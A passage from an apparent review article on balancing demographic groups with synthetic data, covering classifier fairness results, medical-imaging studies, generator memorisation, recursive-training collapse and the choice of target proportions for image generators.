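- In UTKFace, it has to recognise a person's sex, and the researchers had arranged the training data so that most females were adults and most males were children.

For every combination of label and misleading attribute, they generated 5,000 images and kept the best 75% according to CLIP. They pretrained a classifier on these equal groups, then froze all but its last layer and retrained that layer on the real images. One generator was Stable Diffusion as it comes. Another was DreamBooth, which fine-tunes Stable Diffusion on a small set of pictures so that it can imitate them. In a third version, the researchers first sorted each group into clusters of similar pictures and trained a separate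 DreamBooth model on each cluster. They also repeated everything with extremely skewed training data, in which 99.9% of the images fitted the misleading association. The table gives worst-group accuracy in per cent:

| Method | CelebA | CelebA, 99.9% skew | Waterbirds | Waterbirds, 99.9% skew | UTKFace | UTKFace, 99.9% skew |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 47.8 | 31.7 | 63.7 | 29.0 | 74.3 | 31.0 |
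| Group-DRO | 88.9 | 27.2 | 91.4 | 23.5 | 81.6 | 30.5 |
| Stable Diffusion | 76.4 | 77.1 | 74.6 | 69.9 | 62.0 | 67.8 |
| DreamBooth | 82.1 | 78.8 | 89.3 | 82.4 | 57.9 | 66.9 |
| Clustered DreamBooth | 84.1 | 81.8 | 88.1 | 84.2 | 76.0 | 60.5 |

Group-DRO, which uses no synthetic images, performed best in all three comparisons on the original datasets. Its performance collapsed under the extreme skew because it can only give more weight to existing examples, and hardly any were left. The generators' results barely dropped on CelebA and Waterbirds. Stable Diffusion had already learned what blond men look like from its own training data, and even after fine-tuning a model on blond women, the researchers could generate blond men by changing the prompt. The generators' advantage under extreme skew came from this outside knowledge about a group with almost no examples in the dataset.

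Basu and colleagues got weaker results on UTKFace. With the original data, three of the four generation methods they tried did worse than ordinary training, and the fourth, clustered DreamBooth, beat it by less than two points. DreamBooth's pictures of girls covered a narrow range of ages and backgrounds. When the data was extremely skewed, the fine-tuned generators often produced irrelevant pictures for the missing groups, and plain Stable Diffusion did best.

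The methods that improved fairness also lowered average accuracy. On the original CelebA, it was 94.9% with ordinary training, 92.9% with Group-DRO and 88.4% with clustered DreamBooth.

### Pretraining or mixing?

Most earlier work added synthetic images to the real ones. Moroianu and colleagues got more than twice the average gain in AUC by training on the synthetic images first (6.5% against 2.7%). Their comparison is imperfect because the pretrained classifier started from random parameters, while the one trained on mixed images started from a network trained on ordinary photographs. Basu and colleagues found that mixing real and synthetic images in a single training stage lowered performance, probably because the two kinds of image look different.

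The most detailed comparison is by Ibrahim, Elen and colleagues (2026), in *Demographically-Conditioned Synthetic Medical Images for Bias Mitigation and Bias Detection*. They used 168,694 slices from the chest CT scans of 1,718 patients and trained classifiers to tell COVID-19 from normal lungs. Their balanced synthetic set had 2,000 slices for each combination of two sexes, five age bands and two diagnoses, 40,000 in total. They trained classifiers in 22 ways:

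- two with real slices only, either all of them or a class-balanced subset
- two with synthetic slices only
- six with a mixture of the balanced synthetic set and between 500 and 58,499 real slices
- six that pretrained on the balanced synthetic set and then fine-tuned on between 1% and 100% of the real training slices
- six that did the same with a synthetic set in the original proportions.

They scored the classifiers on each of the ten combinations of sex and age, using the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC), which is 1 for perfect predictions and about 0 for random guessing.

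| Training data | Average MCC over groups | Worst-group MCC |
|---|---|---|
| All 58,499 real slices | 0.78 | 0.17 |
| Class-balanced subset of the real slices | 0.73 | 0.20 |
| 500 real slices mixed with balanced synthetic | 0.70 | 0.16 |
| 40,000 real slices mixed with balanced synthetic | 0.85 | 0.31 |
| All real slices mixed with balanced synthetic | 0.85 | 0.33 |
| Balanced synthetic first, then 585 real slices | 0.81 to 0.83 | 0.52 |

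The third and last rows use almost the same data, but the worst-group score is three times as high when the classifier trains on the synthetic slices first. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that real slices can't correct the generator's errors in the mixture because synthetic slices outnumber them 80 to 1. In the two-stage version, the classifier learns general features from the synthetic slices, then adjusts those features to real ones alone at a tenth of the learning rate.

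They also conclude that mixing is harmful when real data are scarce, because the version with 500 real slices scored below both real-only classifiers. But the full-data classifier had over 100 times as many real slices, and none of the 22 training methods used the 500 slices alone. A hospital with only 500 real slices therefore can't tell from this experiment whether adding synthetic ones would hurt performance, although the results do show that pretraining on the synthetic slices would work better than mixing them in.

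In the last row, a classifier fine-tuned on 1% of the real data beat one trained on all of it, which Ibrahim and colleagues describe as a hundredfold gain in data efficiency. But the generator had been trained on 62,829 other real slices, with their diagnoses and demographics. Counting those, the "1%" method used more labelled real slices than the full-data classifier. A hospital with 585 slices could get the same benefit only if someone else had already trained a suitable generator. The same caveat applies to Moroianu and colleagues' finding that fewer than 10,000 real X-rays are enough after synthetic pretraining, because RoentGen-v2 had been trained on the whole Boston training set.

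A potentially more serious problem is that Ibrahim and colleagues' description of their data splits suggests they tested these classifiers on the same slices that trained the generator. If the generator partly reproduces its training images, every classifier trained on its output would have received some information about the test set. The classifiers trained only on real images did not, so comparing the two groups may be unfair. Comparisons between two classifiers that both learned from the generator's output, such as the one that found pretraining better than mixing, are safer because both had the same advantage.

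Worst-group MCC is also fragile. Suppose a group has 200 slices, two of them from a sick patient. A classifier that misses both and raises one false alarm classifies 98.5% of the slices correctly, but its MCC is about zero. The real-only classifier was more than 99% accurate on one real test set, so its worst-group MCC of 0.17 could come from mistakes on very few patients.

*CompDiff enables fair and zero shot medical image generation across demographic intersections* (Ibrahim, Elen and colleagues, 2026) also tested pretraining on chest X-rays. It compared the team's own generator, CompDiff, with RoentGen-v2 in 48 combinations of pretraining and fine-tuning. CompDiff, which handles age, sex and race separately from the clinical text, gave the higher AUC in 40 of them, both in Boston and at Stanford. Mixing real and synthetic X-rays brought no consistent advantage here either.

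Some results favour mixing real and synthetic images. Most of Rehman and colleagues' classifiers reached their highest AUC when trained on a mixture, and Ktena and colleagues achieved their gains with mixtures, tuning the ratio of real to synthetic images for each task. Mixing can work when real images are plentiful or researchers have tuned the ratio.

### Synthetic patients as a test set

A second difficulty is that nobody can reliably measure a classifier's performance on small groups. A hospital with 20 elderly Asian women in its test set can't tell a real disparity from chance. Some researchers therefore generate many synthetic patients from the rare group and test the classifier on those. The test's accuracy depends on how well the generator represents the group, so the results have to be checked against real patients.

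Ibrahim and colleagues ran such a check in the CT study. They took a classifier trained on real slices and estimated its performance in each sex-and-age group on three test sets: a large real one with 746 patients, which served as the reference, a small real one with 187 patients, and a synthetic one as large as the reference. Across the seven of ten groups with enough data to compare, the synthetic set gave the same best-to-worst ranking as the reference, while the small real set's ranking had a correlation of only 0.61 with it.

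How far each estimate was from the reference depended on the size of the group. These are the average errors in MCC:

| Group's size in the small real test set | Error of the small real set | Error of the synthetic set |
|---|---|---|
| Under 1,500 slices | 0.183 | 0.081 |
| 1,500 slices or more | 0.070 | 0.178 |

The synthetic set was better for small groups and worse for large ones. Its error was more than twice as high for the large groups, which is odd because a generator should model those groups best. The good result for small groups may therefore be partly due to chance.

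The reference set was not independent of the generator either. The researchers built the real test sets by pooling 933 patients and dividing them again, but 644 of those patients had supplied the generator's training slices. Only 289 were new to the generator, so at least 457 of the 746 patients in the reference set had supplied training data. Close agreement between synthetic and real patients is weaker evidence when the generator was trained on those real patients.

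The generator may also have had little control over age. A separately trained classifier identified the requested age band in only 33% to 37% of the synthetic slices, compared with 20% expected by chance. It identified the requested sex in about 85%. Either the generator often failed to produce the requested age or the age classifier was poor. In either case, synthetic slices labelled "women under 20" may not represent women under 20, and the training set may not have been balanced by age as intended.

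The CompDiff study has a better design because Ibrahim and colleagues kept a reference set of 28,174 real X-rays out of the training of both the generators and the classifier. They estimated the classifier's AUC for 27 combinations of age, sex and race. For the nine rarest, which had between 6 and 47 images each in the small real test set, the average error was 0.074 with those real images, 0.037 with synthetic images from RoentGen-v2 and 0.023 with synthetic images from CompDiff. For the nine most common combinations, real images gave a smaller average error than CompDiff's images (0.010 versus 0.038).

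For Asian women aged 60 to 80, for example, the classifier's AUC was 0.878 on the 51 real test images, but 0.783 on the reference set of 211 images and 0.777 on CompDiff's synthetic patients. The small real test set made the classifier look much better for these women than it was.

This supports using synthetic patients to decide which small groups to investigate, but not quoting the results as measurements. In a separate test with the same X-ray collection, the overall underdiagnosis rate measured on CompDiff's synthetic patients was off by 9.7 percentage points, and the rates measured on images from the other two generators were off by 23.5 and 28.4 points. AUC depends only on how the classifier ranks patients, but the underdiagnosis rate depends on where their scores fall relative to a fixed threshold, and small differences between real and generated images can shift every score. All the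 X-ray results also come from a single classifier.

### Do the gains come from balance or from more data?

The cleanest test of balancing would compare the same classifier trained on two synthetic sets of equal size from the same generator, one balanced and one in the original proportions. Ibrahim and colleagues' CT study comes closest to this. At every amount of real data, pretraining on the balanced set gave an average MCC about 0.12 higher than pretraining on the set with the original proportions. The balanced set was smaller, with 40,000 slices against 58,499, so the gain can't come from having more data. Any leak from the test set would have raised both scores.

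Still, the balanced set equalised diagnoses as well as groups, so some or all of the benefit might come from having as many sick patients as healthy ones. This is quite plausible given the weak control over age. A third synthetic set, with equal diagnoses but the original shares of each sex and age band, would have separated the effect of balancing diagnoses from that of balancing groups.

Two of Li and colleagues' generators differ only in whether the training examples were resampled, which allows a similar comparison. Full resampling improved the Equal Opportunity score for skin images, where dark skin was rare, but worsened it for brain scans and chest X-rays, where the groups were less unequal to start with. This fits the theoretical expectation that balancing helps only under particular conditions.

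Several of the other gains can't be due to demographic balance. In Ktena and colleagues' chest X-ray experiment, the sex gap shrank by 44.6% with images from a generator conditioned only on diagnosis. The researchers could not specify a patient's sex, so they did not balance the images by sex. Most of Rehman and colleagues' synthetic X-rays were also generated without specified demographics.

RoentGen-v2's dataset offers an indirect test, because it was balanced by sex and race but not by age, which each prompt kept within five years of the original patient's. If balance were the main cause, the underdiagnosis gap should have narrowed more across sex and race than across sex and age. It narrowed by an average of about 19% across both, which more images, or more varied ones, would explain better. However, the benefit of adding images levelled off in the mixed training sets at about 300,000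 synthetic images, roughly five times the number of real ones.

A generator has less information to draw on when it produces tables of patients or defendants, because there is usually no large pretrained model to add outside knowledge. This is consistent with Ma and colleagues' simulations, in which SMOTE did only slightly better than reweighting.

Basu and colleagues' results give a developer with a reasonable number of real examples in every cell a reason to try Group-DRO or another method without synthetic data first. Synthetic images are more promising when a cell is almost empty and a pretrained generator has learned something about it. In that case, the best-supported design is to pretrain on synthetic images and then fine-tune on real ones. The developer can determine fairly easily whether to balance the synthetic set, and by what, by generating it both ways and testing the resulting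 models on real patients whose data was not used to train the generator.

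## What can equal group sizes hide?

Equal counts can hide a lack of variety, as in Basu and colleagues' generated pictures of girls. They can also hide copies of real people, men and women still being shown in different settings, and the loss of typical cases when models train on other models' output.

### Equal shares, unequal quality

Vérine, Pinot and Le Bronnec (2026), in *Equalized Generative Treatment*, prove that a generator can match every target share and still model one group much worse than another. They name two fairness criteria that depend only on shares. Equalized generative odds requires every group to have the same share of the output, and matching generative odds requires each group's share to equal its share of the target distribution. Their own criterion, equalized generative treatment, compares quality instead:

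$$\left|\, D_f(P_a \,\|\, Q_a) - D_f(P_{b} \,\|\, Q_{b}) \,\right| \le \delta \quad \text{for all groups } a, b$$

Here $P_a$ is the target distribution within group $a$, $Q_a$ is the generator's output for that group, and $\delta$ is the largest difference allowed. $D_f$ is an f-divergence, such as the KL divergence. It measures how far apart two distributions are and is zero when they are identical.

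If the shares match and every sample belongs to exactly one group, the overall divergence is a weighted average of the groups' divergences, where $\pi_a$ is group $a$'s share:

$$D_f(P \,\|\, Q) = \sum_a \pi_a\, D_f(P_a \,\|\, Q_a)$$

A model's average divergence can hide large differences between groups. In Vérine and colleagues' simplest example, the data are single numbers, half from a group whose values follow a bell curve centred on −0.5 and half from a group whose curve is centred on 0.5. Each model is a single bell curve, rescaled so that half of its output falls on each side of zero. All the models they compare have an overall divergence of 1. The two groups' divergences are almost equal in one model, but in two others they are 0.02 for one group and 1.98 for the other.

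The theorem extends this to any number of equal-sized groups. For any achievable overall divergence $\epsilon$ above zero, and any gap smaller than $\epsilon$, some generator has matching shares but models one group worse than all the others by at least that gap. The weighted average also limits each group's divergence. With two equal groups, neither group's divergence can exceed twice the overall figure. For a group with a twentieth of the data, the limit is 20 times the overall figure, so a good overall score is least reassuring for the smallest groups.

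The theorem shows only that such generators exist, so Vérine and colleagues also measured real ones. After selecting outputs to match the target shares, they calculated precision (the share of generated samples that resemble real ones) and recall separately for men and women. For diffusion models trained on face photographs, the sexes differed by up to 3.2 points in precision and 7.7 in recall. For language models that wrote short biographies, the differences reached 25.4 and 15.1 points. In most cases precision was higher for women and recall was higher for men, so the samples of women were more realistic but less varied than those of men.

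Their remedy is min-max training, which applies the idea behind Group-DRO to the generator:

$$\min_Q \max_a D_f(P_a \,\|\, Q_a)$$

At each step, training reduces the loss of whichever group currently has the highest. For diffusion models, the algorithm picks the worst group separately at each noise level. It also uses a running average of the losses, so that one odd batch doesn't decide the choice. The table gives the gaps between men and women, in percentage points, for one face generator and one language model:

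| Training | Faces, precision | Faces, recall | Biographies, precision | Biographies, recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2.0 | 4.2 | 25.4 | 15.1 |
| Conditioned on sex | 1.6 | 6.8 | 24.3 | 12.3 |
| Reweighted | 1.8 | 2.3 | 22.9 | 12.3 |
| Min-max | 0.1 | 0.2 | 22.3 | 12.9 |

Min-max training almost closed the gaps for faces but left most of the gap for biographies. On two of the four language models, another method did slightly better than min-max training on precision and recall combined. Conditioning on sex, the most direct way to control each group's share, widened the recall gap for faces.

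In the face experiment, the improvement came with a drop in recall for the better-served sex, from 91.7% to 86.6%. Vérine and colleagues prove that a generator that treats the groups equally can do no better overall than the best available model does on the hardest group, give or take $\delta$, so some loss is hard to avoid. A small gap in quality between the groups can therefore mean that both are modelled badly.

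Balancing the generator's training data does not necessarily equalise quality either. *Are generative models fair?* describes a variational autoencoder trained on 1,668 photographs of skin conditions, half showing light skin and half dark. The model still reconstructed dark skin less accurately. The reason is unclear. Diagnoses were distributed differently between the two groups, and the diffuse rashes in the dark-skin examples may be harder to reconstruct than the sharply outlined lesions in the light-skin ones. The model's uncertainty estimates were about the same for both groups, so they did not reflect the difference in accuracy.

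Rodriguez and Stromberg (2025) found in *CORAL* that diffusion models trained on imbalanced data represent rare classes in much the same way as common ones, so the samples they generate for rare classes borrow features from the common ones. Both the small number of examples and the imbalance itself contributed. This is a reason to balance a generator's training data, as Li and colleagues did, as well as its output.

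If the synthetic records for a small group are poor, a classifier trained on them can perform poorly on that group. In *Synthetic data, real errors* (2023), classifiers trained on a single synthetic dataset did worse on most under-represented groups than classifiers trained on the real data. Using several synthetic datasets, with 20 times as many records in total as the real one, reversed the result.

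### Copying rare cases or forgetting them

A generator trained on images of 40 sick patients from one group may have learned what the disease looks like in that group, or only what those 40 people look like. Dombrowski and Kainz (2026) tested this in *A Data-Interventional Framework for Auditing Privacy and Fairness in Generative Medical Imaging* by adding artificial marks to a few training images. If a generated image shows a mark on a new patient, the generator has learned the mark as a separate feature. If the mark appears only with the original patient, the generator has copied the whole image. If the mark never appears, the generator has forgotten it.

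They first put a mark on one X-ray and varied the size of the training set. With 875 training images, 30,000 generated images included 47 copies of the marked X-ray. With 7,001 training images of the same kind, the copying stopped, but the generator also failed to reproduce the mark, which would have appeared about four times at its training frequency. There were no copies with 28,007 training images either, but only about one was expected, so that result is weaker evidence. Smaller models also tended to copy less, but they too failed to reproduce the rare feature.

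Dombrowski and Kainz then used 38,493 chest X-rays to train generators that accept a condition. They attached marks either to unusual cases, such as those with long and specific reports, or to common ones. When a mark appeared on 20 X-rays with unusual reports, they found it in 195 generated images, close to the expected 200, but 180 of those were copies of training patients. They found it in no generated images when the 20 X-rays shared a common report. A mark that occurred only once never reappeared under any type of condition.

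This is a problem for balancing, which relies on requesting rare cases more often than they occur. If unusual prompts make the model reproduce stored images, many of the hospital's 360 synthetic positives could be near-copies that add nothing to the classifier's training and expose the 40 people they came from. The rates may not carry over to demographic groups, though, because the marks were small patches.

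There is also evidence that rarity can delay memorisation. *Diffusion Models Preferentially Memorize Prototypical Examples* (2026) trained models on artificial data with a known tree structure, and models memorised later when their data included rare classes. This and the earlier finding can both be true, because this one is about how soon a model starts to memorise and the earlier one is about which prompts retrieve what it has memorised.

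Small groups can lose privacy even when the generator copies no record exactly. If the generator fits the region around a person's record unusually closely, an attacker may be able to infer that the record was in the training data. According to *Heterogeneity and Subgrouping in Modern Statistics and AI* (2026), generators overfit in this way disproportionately for under-represented groups. *Position* (2026) adds that people with rare combinations of attributes are the hardest to model and the easiest to re-identify.

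Differential privacy, the standard protection, limits how much any one person's record can affect the trained model, usually by adding noise, but it can also undo the balancing. *Robin Hood and Matthew Effects* (2021) found that one private generator, PrivBayes, evened out the group sizes while another, PATE-GAN, made them more unequal. Classifiers trained on the private synthetic data often lost more accuracy on small groups than on large ones.

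The downstream classifier can leak information too. *When T2I Synthetic Data Backfires* (2026) finds that mixing synthetic images into the training data can make a classifier memorise the real images more. The real images are the hard cases in the mixture because they contain details that the synthetic ones lack.

Researchers usually respond by giving the generator more training data, either by adding unlabelled images, as Ktena and colleagues did, or by pretraining on outside data. But the marked X-rays suggest that more data reduces copying without necessarily improving coverage of the rare group. The added data has to include more members of that group to do both.

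### Attributes linked to the group

Suppose a set of photographs has equal numbers of men and women, but most of the women are in kitchens and most of the men are outdoors. A classifier can still use the setting to guess a person's sex, and the sex to guess what else is in the picture. Resampling can break the link between sex and kitchens if someone has labelled the kitchens. For an attribute $a$ and a group $g$, the aim is

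$$p(a \mid g) = p(a)$$

so that the attribute is equally common in every group. Hirota, Andrews and colleagues (2024), in *Resampled Datasets Are Not Enough*, point out two limits. Resampling can't balance attributes that nobody has labelled, such as colours or the distance between a person and an object. It can also balance dogs, pizzas and couches one at a time while the combination of all three still appears mostly with men. Hirota and colleagues worked with 51 kinds of object, which form 1,275 pairs and 20,825 triples, far too many to balance individually.

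They instead used software to cut the person out of a photograph and an image generator to fill the gap, with a woman in one version and a man in another. Everything outside the gap is then identical for both sexes, whether or not anyone has labelled it. But the generator also fills in the clothing, and generators tend to dress women in brighter colours. For each sex, the researchers therefore generated 30 versions and kept the one that best matched the prompt, the original objects and the original colours.

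They trained object classifiers on the results and tested them on real photographs. The table shows one of these classifiers, with accuracy measured as mean average precision. The third column is the ratio between how often the classifier guessed "man" and "woman" when the people in the test images were masked, so 1 is ideal. Leakage is how much more the predicted objects reveal about a person's sex than the true objects do, so 0 is ideal.

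| Training data | Accuracy | Ratio of guesses | Leakage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 66.4 | 6.3 | 13.4 |
| Over-sampling | 62.6 | 3.8 | 9.7 |
| Sub-sampling | 58.3 | 2.0 | 12.2 |
| Original plus edited images | 66.9 | 4.6 | 8.1 |
| Edited images only | 66.0 | 1.1 | 7.5 |

Using only edited images almost removed the link between setting and sex, with hardly any loss of accuracy. Adding edited images to the originals worked much less well, probably because the edits themselves became linked to sex. If 70% of the original photographs show men, then 70% of the women in the combined set are synthetic, compared with 30% of the men, so any visible trace of editing is evidence that the person is a woman. Using only edited images avoids this problem because everyone in the set is synthetic.

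The hospital's balanced dataset has the same weakness. All its synthetic records belong to group B, whose real records are still only 20% positive. A classifier that can tell real records from synthetic ones could learn this lower prevalence for real B patients and apply it to future patients, who will all be real. The balancing would then have little effect. Pretraining on the synthetic data alone avoids mixing the two kinds of record, although later fine-tuning on real data can bring the original skew back.

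### Training on other models' output

Generated images and text end up online, where developers collect them as training data for new models. A small error in one generator can grow as later models train on its output. Suppose a group's share of each generator's output is 10% smaller than its share of the training data. If each new generator trains only on the previous one's output, the group falls to 59% of its original share after five rounds and 35% after ten.

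Fresh real data slows the decline and eventually stops it. If a fraction $\alpha$ of each training set is synthetic and each generator loses a fraction $b$ of the group, the group's share of the training data follows

$$p_{t+1} = (1-\alpha)\,p_0 + \alpha(1-b)\,p_t$$

With a 10% loss per round, the group's share settles at 91% of its original level if half of each training set is real, and at 53% if a tenth is real. Chance adds to the problem when the group is small. Even an unbiased generator trained on 40 cases in 1,000 would often produce only 34 in the next 1,000. If the count ever reaches zero, only real data can bring the group back.

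In *Fairness Feedback Loops*, Wyllie, Shumailov and Papernot (2024) simulated chains of generators and classifiers in which each model learned from its predecessor. On CelebA faces, accuracy fell by 15% and the minority group disappeared. Some groups fared worse even when the original dataset was unbiased. Filling each training batch with a representative mix of groups reduced the harm.

Later tests show that a group can keep its share of the generated data while losing many of its typical examples. Zhang, Du and Luhan (2026), in *Predicting Rare-Mode Collapse in Recursive Generative Training from Single-Generation Calibration*, used small pictures of clothing, with bags as the rare class at 20%. Each training set combined 72 new real pictures with 56 from the previous generator that the researchers had slightly distorted. After six rounds, a classifier still labelled more than a fifth of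 the output as bags, but the most typical bags had fallen to 57% of their original share. The distortion had caused the classifier to count some T-shirts as bags, which made up for the lost ones. Without the distortion, typical bags fell to 82% of their original share. The experiment used pictures of objects and very small training sets, so the size of the effect for people is unknown.

Proskurina, Gourru and Velcin (2026), in *The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon*, tested a small language model on biographies from 28 professions. They balanced the data by profession, but not by sex within each profession. They repeatedly trained the model on biographies it had completed itself. Its Equal Opportunity score, which combines the gaps between the sexes across all professions, rose from 13.2 to 19.4 over five rounds. The gaps grew for nurses and professors, among others, each in the direction of the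 existing stereotype.

Proskurina and colleagues conclude that bias grows before the usual signs of decline appear, but their evidence for the timing is mixed. Perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, improved from 16.1 to 10.6. However, they calculated it on each round's own training data, and a model's own writing is easy to predict. Accuracy on a general knowledge test fell from 42% to 32% over the same five rounds. When the model wrote whole biographies from a few examples, the bias score peaked at 18.8 and then returned to 13.5, but by then the model was recognising professions less accurately overall.

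Qiao, Du and colleagues (2026) show in *When Sample Selection Bias Precipitates Model Collapse* that filtering synthetic data by comparing it with a narrow set of real data speeds up the loss of rare cases. For example, a hospital that discarded every synthetic record unlike those of its own patients would discard the unusual ones first. Using a reference built from several institutions' data reduced the problem without requiring them to share their raw records.

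### When does a generator exaggerate a skew?

A single round of training often changes group shares very little. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2025) trained image generators on faces and on clothing, without prompts or guidance, and compared 10,000 generated images with real ones in *Bias Analysis in Unconditional Image Generative Models*. For clear-cut attributes, such as eyeglasses or the dataset's male label, the average change was 0.7 points for faces and 1.0 for clothing. For attributes that vary by degree, such as youth or smiling, it was 3.3 and 4.7 points. Some of that larger change comes from where the attribute classifier sets its boundaries. Many faces fall near the boundary between "young" and "not young", so a slight shift in the images changes their classification.

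The changes were larger for a GAN and for a smaller diffusion model, even though the GAN scored about as well on image quality as the large diffusion model. A decrease equal to the average change of 0.7 percentage points would hardly affect a group that makes up half the data, but it would remove about a third of a group that makes up 2%.

Prompt wording is another source of apparent amplification. *The Bias Amplification Paradox in Text-to-Image Generation* (Seshadri, Singh and Elazar, 2024) attributes much of the difference between training data and output to it. Captions in the training data often state a person's sex, while test prompts such as "a photo of the face of an engineer" do not. Across 62 occupations, the apparent amplification averaged 12.6 points. It shrank considerably when the researchers compared the prompts only with similar captions, and it was minimal when they used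 the captions as prompts. Users do write short prompts, though, so they still see the more skewed output.

Amplification is therefore not inevitable. It is most likely when prompts leave out details that the captions included, when strong guidance exaggerates typical features, when the generator is small or poorly trained, or when models train repeatedly on synthetic data with little real data added. *Screening Collapse under Recursive Synthetic Data* (2026) concludes from earlier research that the outcome depends on the quality of the first model, the share of real data and the sample size, as well as on repeated training. *Data Feedback Loops* (2022) found that feedback is more stable when a model's output is about as biased as its training data than when it is more biased.

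### Checks for a dataset maker

A dataset maker can check quality by setting aside real samples before training the generator, then calculating precision and recall for each combination of group and label. Every combination should contribute the same number of samples, because both scores depend on sample size. Low recall means the generator produces too little variety for that combination. Errors in the group labels make these scores less reliable.

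Detecting copying requires comparing synthetic records with the training data. For each synthetic record, software can find the closest training record and the closest record from an equally large set that wasn't used in training. If the generator has learned general patterns, the training record will be closer about half the time. A figure of 80% in one cell would suggest that the generator is copying people in that cell, even if the average over the whole dataset looks normal. Artificial marks like Dombrowski and Kainz's are a stricter test, but they require generating many images when the dataset is large. With one marked image among 28,007, it would take about 280,000 generated images for the mark to be expected ten times.

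To find attributes linked to sex, a dataset maker can mask the people in the images and train a classifier to predict their sex from what remains. If the dataset has equal numbers of men and women and no such links, the classifier should be right about half the time. The dataset maker can also train a classifier to distinguish real records from synthetic ones. If it succeeds, they should check the balance among the real records and among the synthetic ones separately, because the downstream classifier may also be able to distinguish them.

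The most useful precaution against feedback is to keep the original real data and record which later additions are synthetic. Watermarks can help identify synthetic material collected online, and *Data Feedback Loops* mentions that Google researchers marked their translation system's output for this reason. The dataset maker can also run a trial round by training a second generator on the first one's output, then comparing each cell with the real data. The comparison should cover typical examples as well as total numbers, since the bags kept their share of the output while typical bags were disappearing.

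## Who chooses the categories and the target proportions?

Every balancing method needs a list of groups and a target share for each. Jiang and colleagues leave both to the user and take no position on which choices are better. A company that runs a public image generator can't leave these choices entirely to users, because many will type only "a doctor" and the generator still has to depict a particular person.

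### Six targets for one prompt

| Target | 100 pictures of "a doctor" |
|---|---|
| Equal shares | 25 White, 25 Asian, 25 Black, 25 other |
| Shares in the US population | 58 White, 6 Asian, 12 Black, 24 other |
| Shares in the occupation | 55 White, 20 Asian, 6 Black, 19 other |
| Historical accuracy | No fixed answer without a date, but almost all white men for "a doctor in London in 1850" |
| The user's own choice | Whatever the user sets |
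| No intervention | Whatever the model produces, usually people with light skin |

The population row uses the 2020 census and counts Hispanic people under "other". The occupation row comes from an example in *Who Defines Fairness?* (Nizam and Davis, 2026), which got the shares from a language model. The example doesn't name a country, but the figures almost certainly don't describe the whole world, since China and India alone have millions of doctors.

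Google and OpenAI have both defended showing a wider mix of people than their models produce by default, though neither promised strictly equal shares. Raghavan (2024), in *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better*, explained that Google's users come from all over the world and that someone who asks for football players may want to see a range of people. According to the *DALL·E 3 System Card* (2023), OpenAI deliberately chose to portray people more diversely when a prompt leaves their identity open. OpenAI acknowledged that the mix might not match the population of any actual place.

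When every group gets an equal share, the size of that share depends on how someone defined the groups. Splitting "other" into three groups raises the total from four to six, so the same rule gives each group about 17 of every 100 pictures instead of 25.

Population and occupation shares both tie the pictures to facts, which matters if viewers take them as evidence about the world, but they tie them to different facts. Matching the population would show twice as many Black doctors as matching the makeup of the profession, and would hide the under-representation of Black Americans in medicine. Pictures that match the profession would show this gap, but would also repeat the results of past exclusion. Nizam and Davis object for a similar reason to using arrest records as the target for "a person suspected of a crime", because those records partly reflect how the police work.

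The demand for historical accuracy applies only to prompts that specify a time and place. Raghavan accepted it without reservation for people in specific cultural or historical contexts. It is compatible with using any of the other targets for undated prompts.

Even if users can choose the categories and proportions, most people who want a picture of a doctor will probably never open a settings page, so the developer's default still determines most of what they see.

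The remaining position is that developers should leave the output alone. The closest official statement of it is a US executive order, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (Federal Register, 2025), which lists "manipulation of racial or sexual representation in model outputs" among the practices that distort AI. Unadjusted output is often inaccurate, and the order doesn't claim otherwise. In OpenAI's early trial of DALL·E 3, the images showed mostly young, white women, a mix that matches neither doctors nor the public.

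The developer's decisions always affect the output. OpenAI found that its filters for sexual images had removed a disproportionate number of pictures of women from the training data, and that loosening the filters reduced the model's bias against generating women. Because the result depends on the filter setting, anyone who describes it as "no intervention" needs to specify which setting was used.

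### Testing a declared target

Nizam and Davis built a system in which the user states the target and can then check the output against it. It works as follows:

1. The user asks for equal shares, for statistics from a chosen region, or for some other mix.
2. A language model (GPT-4o in the experiments) lists the relevant groups and their shares, with its sources and a confidence score.
3. If it finds no reliable statistics, the system falls back on equal shares of the six skin types on the Fitzpatrick scale, which dermatologists developed.
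4. Software divides the planned number of images among the groups and names one group in each prompt.
5. Other software measures the skin tone in each finished face.

The experiment covered 30 occupations, ten each of high, moderate and low status, and six other prompts such as "a smiling person". For each occupation, Realistic Vision, a version of Stable Diffusion, made 50 images from the unchanged prompt and 50 for each of three targets: equal shares, a moderate tilt toward one group, and a heavy concentration on one group. It also made 100 images for each of the other prompts, for a total of 6,600 images.

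The unchanged prompts produced images with lighter skin for high-status jobs than for low-status jobs. In high-status jobs, 69% of the images showed skin type II, the second lightest, and under 2% showed the two darkest types. In low-status jobs, the two darkest types made up more than 48%. When the target was equal shares, type II fell to 27% of the high-status images and the two darkest types rose to 30%.

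To score the results, Nizam and Davis grouped skin tones into light, medium and dark and added up the squared differences between the actual shares $p_i$ and the target shares $q_i$:

$$\text{error} = \sum_{i=1}^{3} (p_i - q_i)^2$$

If the target is a third each, a split of 59:33:8 scores about 0.13 and a split of 46:33:21 about 0.03. The comparison also includes three earlier methods, run on the same prompts: EntiGen, which adds fixed phrases to the prompt; ITI-GEN, which learns artificial words from reference photographs; and Fair Diffusion, which steers the denoising.

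| Method | Error in low-status jobs | Error in moderate-status jobs | Error in high-status jobs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged prompt | 0.087 | 0.122 | 0.179 |
| Declared equal shares | 0.039 | 0.027 | 0.023 |
| Fair Diffusion | 0.170 | 0.009 | 0.077 |
| ITI-GEN | 0.388 | 0.274 | 0.344 |
| EntiGen | 0.535 | 0.294 | 0.305 |

EntiGen and ITI-GEN made the skew worse by overshooting. With EntiGen, 93% of the people in low-status jobs had dark skin. Nizam and Davis think this happens because captions in the training data mention dark skin more often than light skin, so the model responds strongly to "dark skin" and hardly at all to "light skin". Naming a group in a fixed number of prompts worked better. It also reduced the average error on three other models: from 0.147 to 0.013 on SDXL Turbo, from 0.039 to 0.012 on Stable Diffusion 1.5, and from 0.029 to 0.007 on DALL·E 2.

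Some of the published numbers are inconsistent. If 69% of the high-status images were type II and under 2% were dark, the error for the unchanged prompts must have been at least 0.227, not the published 0.179. This discrepancy is too small to cast doubt on the large drop in skew, but it makes the exact percentages of improvement unreliable.

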